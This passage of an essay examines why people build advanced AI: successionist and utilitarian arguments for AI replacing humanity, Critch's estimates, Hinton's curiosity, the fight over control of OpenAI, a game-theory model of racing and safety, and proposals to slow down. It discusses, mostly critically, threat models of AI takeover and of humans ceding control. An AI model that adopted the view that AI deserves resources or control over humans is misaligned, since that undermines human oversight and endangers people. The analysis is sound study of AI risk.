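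Some of these ideas are openly religious. According to Samuel, Verdon describes e/acc as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. In the Gray Area podcast episode *The people who want AI to replace us*, Samuel discusses how successionism borrows old ideas about salvation and transcendence. Faith of this kind could make a motive harder to give up, because someone who trusts the universe to produce something better than us could see almost any outcome, including human extinction, as a sign that things were going to plan. A person who builds AI to cure cancer, by contrast, would lose their reason if it turned out to be useless in medicine.

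### AI minds that could be happier than people

A total utilitarian judges an outcome by adding up all the happiness in it and subtracting all the suffering, regardless of who feels them. On this view, if AI systems were conscious, their wellbeing would count as much as ours.

Critics of utilitarianism have long used the thought experiment of a utility monster, a creature that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian should give it everything. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, suggests that AI systems could be like this and uses the friendlier name "super-beneficiary". Hendrycks quotes the paper's conclusion that, in the long run, total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by such minds "rather than life as we know it".

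A human body uses about 100 watts. If a conscious AI ran on 10 watts and enjoyed its existence twice as much as a person does, the energy that keeps one person alive would support ten AIs, which together would have 20 times that person's wellbeing.

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. They do not recommend giving the AIs everything. A total utilitarian would lose almost nothing by agreeing to this compromise, and people could also do very well. If AI made the world economy a million times bigger, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the whole world produces today.

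Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. He argues that the split shows where utilitarians' priorities lie, and that they would almost certainly pick the AIs if they had to choose. That does not follow for everyone who likes the compromise, since someone unsure which moral theory is right may want to act partly on each. There is also a practical problem, because people with 0.01% of the resources could not make the AIs keep to the agreement.

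The argument also depends on AI being able to feel. If it can't, giving it 99.99% of all resources would waste almost all of them. If AI can suffer, a badly designed system might be miserable, and a utilitarian would want fewer copies of it.

### Whether a better successor is a reason to hurry

People who think AI would be a worthy successor have a strong reason to care which AI they get. Alexander contrasts his hopeful story with one in which an unconscious AI with no art or philosophy kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something between the two by default, and thinks it will take deliberate work to produce the kind of AI he would trust with the future. An effective altruist who replied to Hendrycks online similarly argued that a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals, so it would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, human or artificial.

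For a total utilitarian, the case for delaying AI to make it safer is very strong if misaligned AI would be even slightly worse than aligned AI. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that waiting 10 million years would waste less than 1% of the future's value, so waiting one year would waste less than a billionth of it. Suppose the future is worth 1 if aligned AI shapes it and *v* if misaligned AI does. A year of safety work that made misalignment one percentage point less likely would gain 0.01 × (1 − *v*), which is more than a billionth unless *v* is above 0.9999999. If the misaligned AI's future were equally likely to be worth nothing or as much as the aligned one, *v* would average 0.5, and the gain would be at least five million times the loss.

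Matthew Barnett of Mechanize challenges this step in *The standard case for delaying AI*. He argues that an impartial utilitarian has no inherent reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. If misaligned AIs would on average create as much value as aligned ones (*v* = 1), delaying AI adds no value to the distant future, though extinction would still be a tragedy for the people alive at the time.

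Barnett is right that human control and total wellbeing are different goals, and that a utilitarian cannot assume that one leads to the other. But his argument requires a misaligned AI's civilisation to be as good on average as an aligned AI's, which is a much stronger claim than that it might be. A reader who replied to *A reflection on the posts I have written* argued that a pause would make sense even if AI succession were acceptable, because developers could use the time to give AI a better psychology and make it more likely to form peaceful coalitions. Some traits are probably worse than others whatever values the AI has.

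Believing that AI has moral worth does little to justify rushing its development. An accelerationist who values growth for its own sake can still want speed, as can someone who thinks aligned and misaligned AI would be equally good. But someone who wants a happy or wise successor to humanity should usually want its makers to take their time.

### Hendrycks's charge and Critch's estimates

In his essay of 9 September 2026, Hendrycks argues that utilitarians in AI companies endanger humanity more than accelerationists do, because utilitarians seem more common among the industry's leaders and because a theory about wellbeing sounds compassionate. Accelerationists have more reason to keep quiet. Michael Druggan, for example, posted accelerationist opinions on X and then announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of his posts about "AI philosophy".

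Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the utilitarians he worries about want humans to die out. He fears what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormous amount of AI happiness. If voters decided to keep AI under human control, utilitarians who believed that AI would govern better might release systems capable of taking over, even at some risk of human extinction. He calls this an "insider threat" and thinks the government should eventually block such people's influence.

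Much of his evidence for that influence consists of marriages, shared houses and other ties between Anthropic's staff and the founders of effective altruism. These ties show that the people know one another, but not how they would act in the situation he fears. A government could try to prevent that situation by restricting who can release a dangerous model, which would protect the public from reckless employees whatever their philosophy.

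Hendrycks cites two estimates by Critch of how common these beliefs are. About 5% of AI professionals supposedly think that AI will be fitter for survival and that humanity should accept going extinct, as most species eventually do. About 10% would be comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better without us. Hendrycks counts the 10% as utilitarians, but a person could think AI morally superior because it was more honest or less violent, without believing that happiness is all that matters.

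Both figures are Critch's own estimates, and he does not explain in the essay how he reached them. He made a similar estimate in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), guessing that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt okay about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

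Critch's figures come from hundreds of conversations with people he happened to know, and he does not report asking them all the same question. This makes the figures less reliable than those from a random sample. In a random sample of 300, a true share of 10% would usually come out between about 7% and 13%. Some of the people Critch spoke to may also have been joking or enjoying a provocative argument, while others may have hidden what they thought. If nobody belongs to both of the groups that Hendrycks describes, they add up to 15%, which is more than the highest figure Critch gave in 2024.

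Critch also counts people who accept extinction for reasons unrelated to AI's worth, including selfishness, short-sightedness and anger at what humanity has done to the environment. His 2024 range is therefore best read as a guess about how many developers would tolerate extinction. The share who build AI because they want a successor is probably smaller.

Effective altruists who discussed Hendrycks's essay objected that their movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. A utilitarian can also favour human control if she doubts that AI can feel or that it would build a good future. One effective altruist complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its implications, which slave owners would also have disliked. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, under which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to.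 His critics replied that this could excuse racism.

The reply about extinction is mostly fair, but it depends on what "extinction" means. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have used "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By that definition, humanity could survive the death of every biological person. Hendrycks says that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished threats to humans from threats to all intelligent life originating on Earth, which would include AI. So two people can both make preventing extinction their priority but disagree about whether replacement by AI would count as extinction.

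People who care most about the far future may also now pay more attention to dangers other than human extinction, such as a few people gaining extreme power. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* reports this shift as an impression and does not measure it, and people who worry about dictators can still care about extinction.

### Whether these beliefs bring money or speed

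The clearest link between e/acc and investment is Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Samuel, he put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers. This is weak evidence that e/acc motivated the investment, because Tan invests in start-ups for a living and may just have expected a profit. Verdon is a better example, since he founded both the movement and a company whose product would serve its aims.

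Barnett is also trying to bring about the kind of future he defends. He has written that he is comfortable with many scenarios in which AI becomes noticeably riskier if that speeds up progress. He thinks favouring human control is "an arbitrary form of speciesism". But he also wants AI to help people alive now, and this could be enough to keep him working on automation even if he changed his mind about the moral worth of machines.

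Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York symposium. Faggella told one speaker, who wanted AI to remain a tool, that most people in the room disagreed with him. Some guests may have come out of curiosity, however, and Samuel could quote only the keynote speakers by name. If employers punish people for expressing these beliefs publicly, more staff may hold them than outsiders can see, but secrecy does not show that the beliefs are common.

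Many more people in the industry may expect humans to lose control than want it to happen. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this expectation *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He imagines a company whose AI does nearly everything better than people can. Human managers would only slow the company down, so competition would push its owners to hand control to the AI, and the same thing could happen throughout the economy.

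Arguments between companies can obscure the difference between handing control to AI and believing that AI deserves it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz discusses an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. The report said "top AI executives" were pushing back against this view, but Mowshowitz thinks the pushback came largely from OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. He suspects that most AI companies know handing over control would be unpopular and a poor solution, but have no better plan. If he is right, the companies could give up control without believing that AI deserves it.

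Successionism may have had its largest effect on funding through Musk, who opposed it. If he is right that his quarrel with Page led to OpenAI, Page's opinion helped speed up AI by provoking Musk into funding a competitor.

Critch fears that successionists will matter much more once AI can run whole industries. People willing to replace human workers and customers with machines could become richer than people who are not, and use their wealth to replace more of them. He thinks 1–10% of humanity might be enough to drive this process, and in 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out. A commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The commenter expected that getting them to agree that extinction was approaching, and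 on which policies would prevent it, would be harder than finding support for stopping it.

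## Curiosity, recognition and the wish for control

Some people build AI because the problems fascinate them, because success would bring them recognition, or because they want to be in charge. Unlike successionists, who argue for what they want, they seldom defend the work on those grounds. These motives give no one else a reason to accept the risk, but someone who has them may keep working on AI even after losing confidence that it will turn out well.

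### Hinton, Oppenheimer and "technically sweet" problems

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples and underlie today's AI. In 2015 he told Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). This is good evidence of his motive, because he could have given more flattering reasons.

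Geoffrey Hinton was originally curious about the brain. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he traces this interest to about 1965, when a school friend suggested that the brain might spread each memory over many cells, as a hologram spreads an image. He told the podcast Theory & Practice in 2022 that he then took a degree in psychology and decided that psychologists were "completely clueless" about how things worked. He said this a year before his public warnings about AI, so he was not yet answering critics. After winning the Nobel, he told the investment firm Radical Ventures that his failed theory of the brain had turned out to be a good way for computers to learn. His case shows that someone can speed up AI while trying to answer a different question.

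When people asked Hinton how he could work on a potentially dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer had said that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. By May 2023 Hinton had stopped doing this, according to a newspaper profile reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star.

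Oppenheimer made the remark in 1954, at a hearing about his security clearance. He gave the atomic bomb as an example, but he was explaining how his views on the hydrogen bomb had changed. In 1949 he had sat on a committee that opposed a crash programme to build one. The design at the time looked unlikely to work, and building it might have used up materials for between 20 and 80 ordinary atomic bombs. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that the programme was then "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) uses this line as a heading.

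He also testified that the world would have been somewhat safer if neither side had developed the weapon. What had changed was whether it would work. An objection that depends partly on a technology failing gets weaker just as the technology becomes dangerous, and the same could happen to objections to AI. (Oppenheimer was defending himself against doubts about his loyalty, so he had a reason to stress his technical objections over his moral ones.)

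### Curiosity and permission

People can want to do dangerous work out of curiosity and use a separate argument to justify it. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The excuse may be true, but he had done the work for another reason.

Teller used similar reasoning about the hydrogen bomb in an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, quoted in Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*. If the bomb was possible, he wrote, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and scientists could only delay it by some years. He added that knowing the full extent of the danger might make international control more stable. Both claims could be right, but they also allowed him to pursue the weapon he later helped to invent.

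Researchers who think the danger from AI is half a century away can also feel free to enjoy the discoveries and leave the danger to others. In 2015 Hinton expected AI to match human reasoning no sooner than 2070, when he would have been over 120. In December 2024 he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected and he wished he had considered safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). By November 2026 he thought people might have been better off never developing AI.

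A person who already wants to do the work may also keep looking for a justification until they find one. Suppose a researcher considers five bad arguments for joining a project, and each has a 20% chance of convincing her. If her reactions are independent, the chance that at least one convinces her is 67%. Someone with no wish to join would have stopped looking after the first argument failed.

Curiosity does not always outweigh concern about the technology. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn people about AI, though he later told Radical Ventures that the Nobel had not satisfied his curiosity. He was 75 when he left and had much less to lose than a researcher at the start of a career.

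### Recognition and good colleagues

Hinton also wanted to succeed. He told his Nobel interviewer that he knew early on he had to be "a successful academic or a failure". In the 1980s he and his collaborator Terry Sejnowski agreed to split the money if only one of them won a prize for Boltzmann machines, an early kind of neural network. He had dreamt of winning a Nobel for working out how the brain works, according to CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. The prize he dreamt of was for the discovery he was curious about, so his curiosity and his wish for recognition are hard to separate.

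Curiosity and the wish for recognition affect the speed of AI development differently. A researcher who only wants to know the answer can be content if somebody else finds it, but one who wants the credit has to be first. She may lose that credit if her laboratory alone pauses for a year, whereas a year's pause by every laboratory need not change the order in which they finish. Researchers who want credit should therefore find a coordinated slowdown much easier to accept than a pause by their own employer alone.

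OpenAI's leaders thought that researchers wanted to work with the best people. In February 2016 Elon Musk wrote that the new laboratory needed a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Two years later Greg Brockman told him that OpenAI had the most "talent dense" team in the field and was known for it, and that pay was almost the only reason it lost recruits. Brockman wanted to keep Musk as a donor, so he had a reason to praise the team. If he was right, good colleagues attracted people to OpenAI, but some still chose a higher salary elsewhere.

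Researchers also need equipment. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI published, Ilya Sutskever wrote that building AI on slow computers was like studying the universe with a particle accelerator that is too small. The month before, he had estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A curious researcher who agrees has good reason to join one of the few companies that can afford such experiments, even if she cares little about its products or mission.

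### What developers of open models say

Hinton is unusually successful, so his motives may not be typical. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that release language models for others to download and adapt. The researchers first listed the 250 most downloaded models that met their criteria on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Six interviewees came from projects on that list. The list lacked community efforts, so the researchers chose the other 11 interviewees' projects from their own knowledge of the field.

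Most interviews lasted 30–60 minutes. One researcher sorted each transcript by theme and a second checked the result. They stopped after 17 interviews, when they agreed that more would add little.

| Motive | What developers said |
|---|---|
| Science | A researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer institute and his supervisor proposed an open version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2021 out of scientific interest. |
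| Openness | AI Singapore treats its models as public infrastructure, so that no single company or country captures the benefits. Norway's National Library releases what it can because taxpayers fund it. |
| Recognition and careers | A member of the BigScience project said that laboratories release models "to get recognition and to shape the narrative". A member of Masakhane, an African language project, said that open work brings academics more citations. |
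| Strategy | A developer at SCB 10X, which belongs to a Thai bank, said that nobody knows how good a private model is. Colleagues hoped that sharing would help Thailand catch up with the big technology companies. |

An interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group also spoke of passion, guessing that half of China's open-source AI community were doctoral students who did little but sleep and work.

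The study interviewed 17 people chosen for variety, so it can show which motives exist but not how common they are. One of its four researchers works for Hugging Face, whose own model team was among the projects studied. The sample includes Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The interviews were about working together on open models, and a developer's reason for sharing a model may differ from her reason for building it.

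The motives people mention probably depend partly on the question they are asked. These developers spoke freely about recognition and careers. But when Jasmine Sun asked researchers why they build something they think is dangerous, Qureshi's list of the motives Sun found included neither curiosity nor recognition. A question about danger prompts people to justify themselves, and a wish for fame is a poor justification.

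### Curiosity about safety

Curiosity can also lead people to work on making AI safer, because important unsolved problems attract curious scientists. Hinton says "the research question" is how to stop AI systems from ever wanting to take control, and that nobody knows the answer, according to Rothman's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*.

Curious people also look for faults in existing models. A developer at the nonprofit Ai2 told Linåker and colleagues about outside researchers who had found that certain fragments of text repeatedly make language models fail, partly because those fragments appeared too rarely in the training data. Ai2 followed up the finding and improved its models. This made them more reliable but may also have made them more capable, so curiosity about faults may advance capabilities as well as safety.

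Curiosity did not lead Hinton to AI safety quickly either. He had been thinking about how brains learn for more than half a century before he began warning the public about AI. Funding could make the shift easier for others. Hinton wants AI companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, which would give researchers who want to run large experiments more reason to choose that field. When CBS News asked the companies how much they currently use for safety, none gave a figure.

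### The struggle for control of OpenAI

In 2017 OpenAI's leaders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing, but then disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI published many of their emails to defend itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, and it chose which ones to release. Both sides also testified at the 2026 trial, which ended when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

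Musk wanted to be chief executive and majority shareholder. Shivon Zilis, his go-between with OpenAI, reported that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50–60%. He also wanted to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would each have one seat. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly.

Musk told the jury that new investors would have reduced his majority over time, as they had at Tesla, his car company, of which he now owns about 15%. OpenAI replied that nothing guaranteed this, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*. Musk's four appointees would have been a majority on a board of seven, a third of a board of 12 and a quarter of a board of 16. But under his proposal, all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new one, so any two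 of his appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority. Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract making his control temporary, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

Sutskever and Brockman feared an "AGI dictatorship". In an email, they noted that Musk said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They also distrusted Altman's motives, and told him they did not understand why the title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals.

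Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He later testified that they had gone back on an agreement and wanted as many shares as possible for themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

Altman told the jury that when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, also quote Altman's view that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Altman was not a neutral witness, since he had wanted the same job as Musk and got it. Helen Toner, a former director, testified that the board removed Altman in 2023 partly because he resisted its oversight.

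In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that either OpenAI or Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both, needed a major expansion. OpenAI says he proposed making it part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had already warned him that Tesla's duty to maximise returns for its shareholders was incompatible with OpenAI's mission. Musk resigned as co-chair in February and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only company that could raise enough money.

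Money alone is a poor explanation of the quarrel between Musk and Altman. Hinton thinks both men understand the risks of AI but would "rather have the money", as he said in an interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. But Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he has an indirect one through Y Combinator. According to OpenAI, Musk said he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

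The need for computing power explains why Musk wanted Tesla's budget, but not why he needed everyone to know who was in charge. But he kept paying rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, two years after he left, which he would have had little reason to do if he had only wanted control of the lab.

People can also want control because they sincerely fear that AI in the wrong hands would be a disaster. If they trust themselves more than anyone else, taking control looks like a safety measure. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions whose correctness was not obvious to others. Someone with this fear behaves much like someone who enjoys power, until somebody proposes an arrangement in which nobody can rule alone. Sutskever and Brockman proposed looking for such an arrangement, and offered to give up their own shares and control and make themselves easy to fire. Musk ended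 the discussion, although by then he may have distrusted them too much to believe the offer.

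## Would advanced AI arrive as fast without any one builder or funder?

Hinton's "normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work, is the replaceability argument. If others would always do the work that a company or investor didn't, taking part can change who leads the industry but not how quickly it moves. Otherwise, each newcomer makes AI arrive sooner and gives existing developers another rival to fear.

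A founder who wants to cure diseases sooner has to believe that the cures would come later without her, while a founder who builds something dangerous because others would build it anyway has to believe that it would come just as soon. Nobody can fully rely on both beliefs, since a company that claims to have brought cures forward by a year has also brought the dangers forward by a year. Amodei partly avoids this conflict by claiming that Anthropic changes how people build AI as well as when. Profit and curiosity hardly depend on either belief, because a shareholder earns the same return whether or not her money sped up AI, and a researcher can enjoy a problem that somebody else would have solved.

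### A model of the race

Even a newcomer who doesn't bring AI forward could make its arrival more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use game theory to work out how competition affects caution. Their model has four steps:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
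3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with caution. When *μ* is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much ground as the gap between the best and worst possible teams. When *μ* is larger, cutting corners helps less.

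Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

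If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, the probability of avoiding disaster. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of a safe outcome's value that the second team loses if the leader wins. The second team therefore won't try to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and *e* = 1, the highest safety level it can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* falls to 0.5, that level doubles to 0.6.

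In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and weak teams take the most risk. When *μ* is 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

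Hostility always makes a disaster more likely, and the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. If *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four others. If everyone's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%. Frontier companies publish test scores for their released models, so they know a good deal about one another, and the exception offers little reassurance.

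Each further team adds less risk than the one before. When nobody knows anyone's capability and *μ* and *e* are both 1, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, but a sixth raises it only from 80% to 83%. An early entrant such as OpenAI would therefore do more harm than a company that joined a crowded field.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of *μ* and *e*. The model also doesn't include time, so it covers the pressure that newcomers add but not whether they make AI arrive sooner. It assumes that all teams care equally about avoiding disaster, so it can't represent a company that is more careful than its rivals or that raises their standards. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would have only vague information about one another and would dislike some rivals more than others.

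The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* replied that developers might have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world. Customers avoid unreliable products, but this gives developers less reason to prevent a rare catastrophe than a common fault. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that enforced a minimum safety level of 0.9 would keep the modeled chance of disaster at or below 10%, however many teams competed.

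Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. But a merger also concentrates power, which OpenAI's founders said they feared about Google. People should want fewer developers if they worry mainly about a reckless race, but may want more if they worry mainly about a dictator.

### When a careful newcomer helps

Suppose the existing developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab enters with a 30% chance of taking the lead, and if it leads, the risk falls to 6%. The overall risk becomes 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.8%, which is 1.2 percentage points lower than before. The lab's entry makes a catastrophe less likely only if the added competition raises the total risk by less than that. If the lab stays careful and only its rivals hurry, the benefit disappears once their risk rises from 10% to about 11.7%.

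Any risk added by an earlier arrival must be subtracted from the same 1.2 points. If the lab's work brings powerful AI forward by six months, and six more months of preparation would have cut the risk by half a point, only 0.7 points remain to offset the extra pressure.

The result also depends on who would have taken the lab's place:

- **Nobody.** The founders have to count all the speed and pressure they added against their 1.2 points.
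- **An equally careful lab.** The founders change nothing, for better or worse. If there was only a 50% chance that such a lab would appear, the good and the harm both halve, so an entry that was harmful is still harmful.
- **A company as careless as the others.** The extra competition would have happened anyway, and the founders can claim the whole gain.

"Someone else would do it" therefore fully excuses the careful lab's effect on the race only if another company would have added as much pressure. By the same argument, the lab is useful only if that company would have been less careful.

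### What past entrants changed

Rivals reacted at once to OpenAI's founding, but Microsoft backed OpenAI in 2019 out of fear of Google's language models. The technology would therefore probably have spread without OpenAI.

Advanced AI might have spread more slowly without OpenAI, since Microsoft's executives doubted they could easily catch up alone. OpenAI also trained people who went on to found Anthropic. How much a company speeds up AI depends partly on the competitors its staff later start, and these may account for a large part of OpenAI's effect.

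ChatGPT's clearest effect was on when companies released products. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from most of the public. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT came out. Google could not have invented the technology in two months, so ChatGPT mainly prompted it to release what it already had. The effect on research is harder to isolate. ChatGPT surely persuaded some of the investors who have since paid for chips and data centres. Better models would have persuaded them eventually, but nobody can say how many months or years later.

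The gaps between companies give a rough idea of how much difference one developer makes now. After the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases drew wide attention, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November 2026 that the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. It might seem that the frontier would be only a few months behind where it is if the leading company had never existed.

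That estimate is too low if the others learn from the leader. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" Claude and GPT, or training their own systems on those models' output. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the method, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). To the extent that Chinese companies rely on American models, they would be further behind if Americans had gone more slowly. This weakens the claim that China would build the same thing just as fast on its own.

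Anthropic also thinks its methods would help competitors. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing what drives the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also gave a commercial reason for secrecy. Either reason suggests that Anthropic believed its rivals had not already discovered everything it knows.

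### Replacing money and people

OpenAI's history is a partial test of whether one funder matters. Microsoft filled the funding gap that Musk left, but only after more than a year, and OpenAI had to create a for-profit arm first. In 2026, demand for Anthropic's shares exceeded supply by so much that if one investor had stayed away for moral reasons, others would have bought those shares almost immediately. An early donor is much harder to replace than a late shareholder, but a large group of investors who refuse together can restrict a company's funding even when no single investor could.

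Some researchers are also hard to replace. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Meta would not have paid that much if it could easily have found someone like him elsewhere. But his pay doesn't measure how much he speeds up the industry, since he was already working on AI at Apple, which lost what Meta gained.

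When a researcher resigns, AI development probably slows a little, but by less than the researcher's whole contribution. If the company hires a replacement from a rival, the rival has to fill a vacancy, and so on until a company hires someone from outside the field. The industry then has as many researchers as before, though the last one hired may be less skilled than the one who left.

People who resign can have a larger effect by explaining why, because a former insider's warning is harder to replace than an engineer's work. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were putting competition before safety. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

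AI may make it easier to replace individual researchers but harder to catch up with leading companies. Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*. People often misjudge their own productivity, but METR also concluded that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. If so, a company loses less when one person leaves, and rivals without access to its unreleased models cannot match its pace just by hiring.

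### The proposal to slow down together

People who build AI only because others would build it anyway have a good reason not to stop alone, but they should welcome an agreement that slows everyone down. People who want cures as soon as possible, or who mainly want to win, have more reason to resist such an agreement. The reactions to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 therefore give some evidence about which of these motives matter to the people who run AI companies.

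Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of lasting access an employee has, so they could check whether the company kept its promises. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find a way to verify it. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take by itself.

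Amodei's main competitors agreed at once. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Nadella also backed the evaluators and said that a handful of organisations must not control AI.

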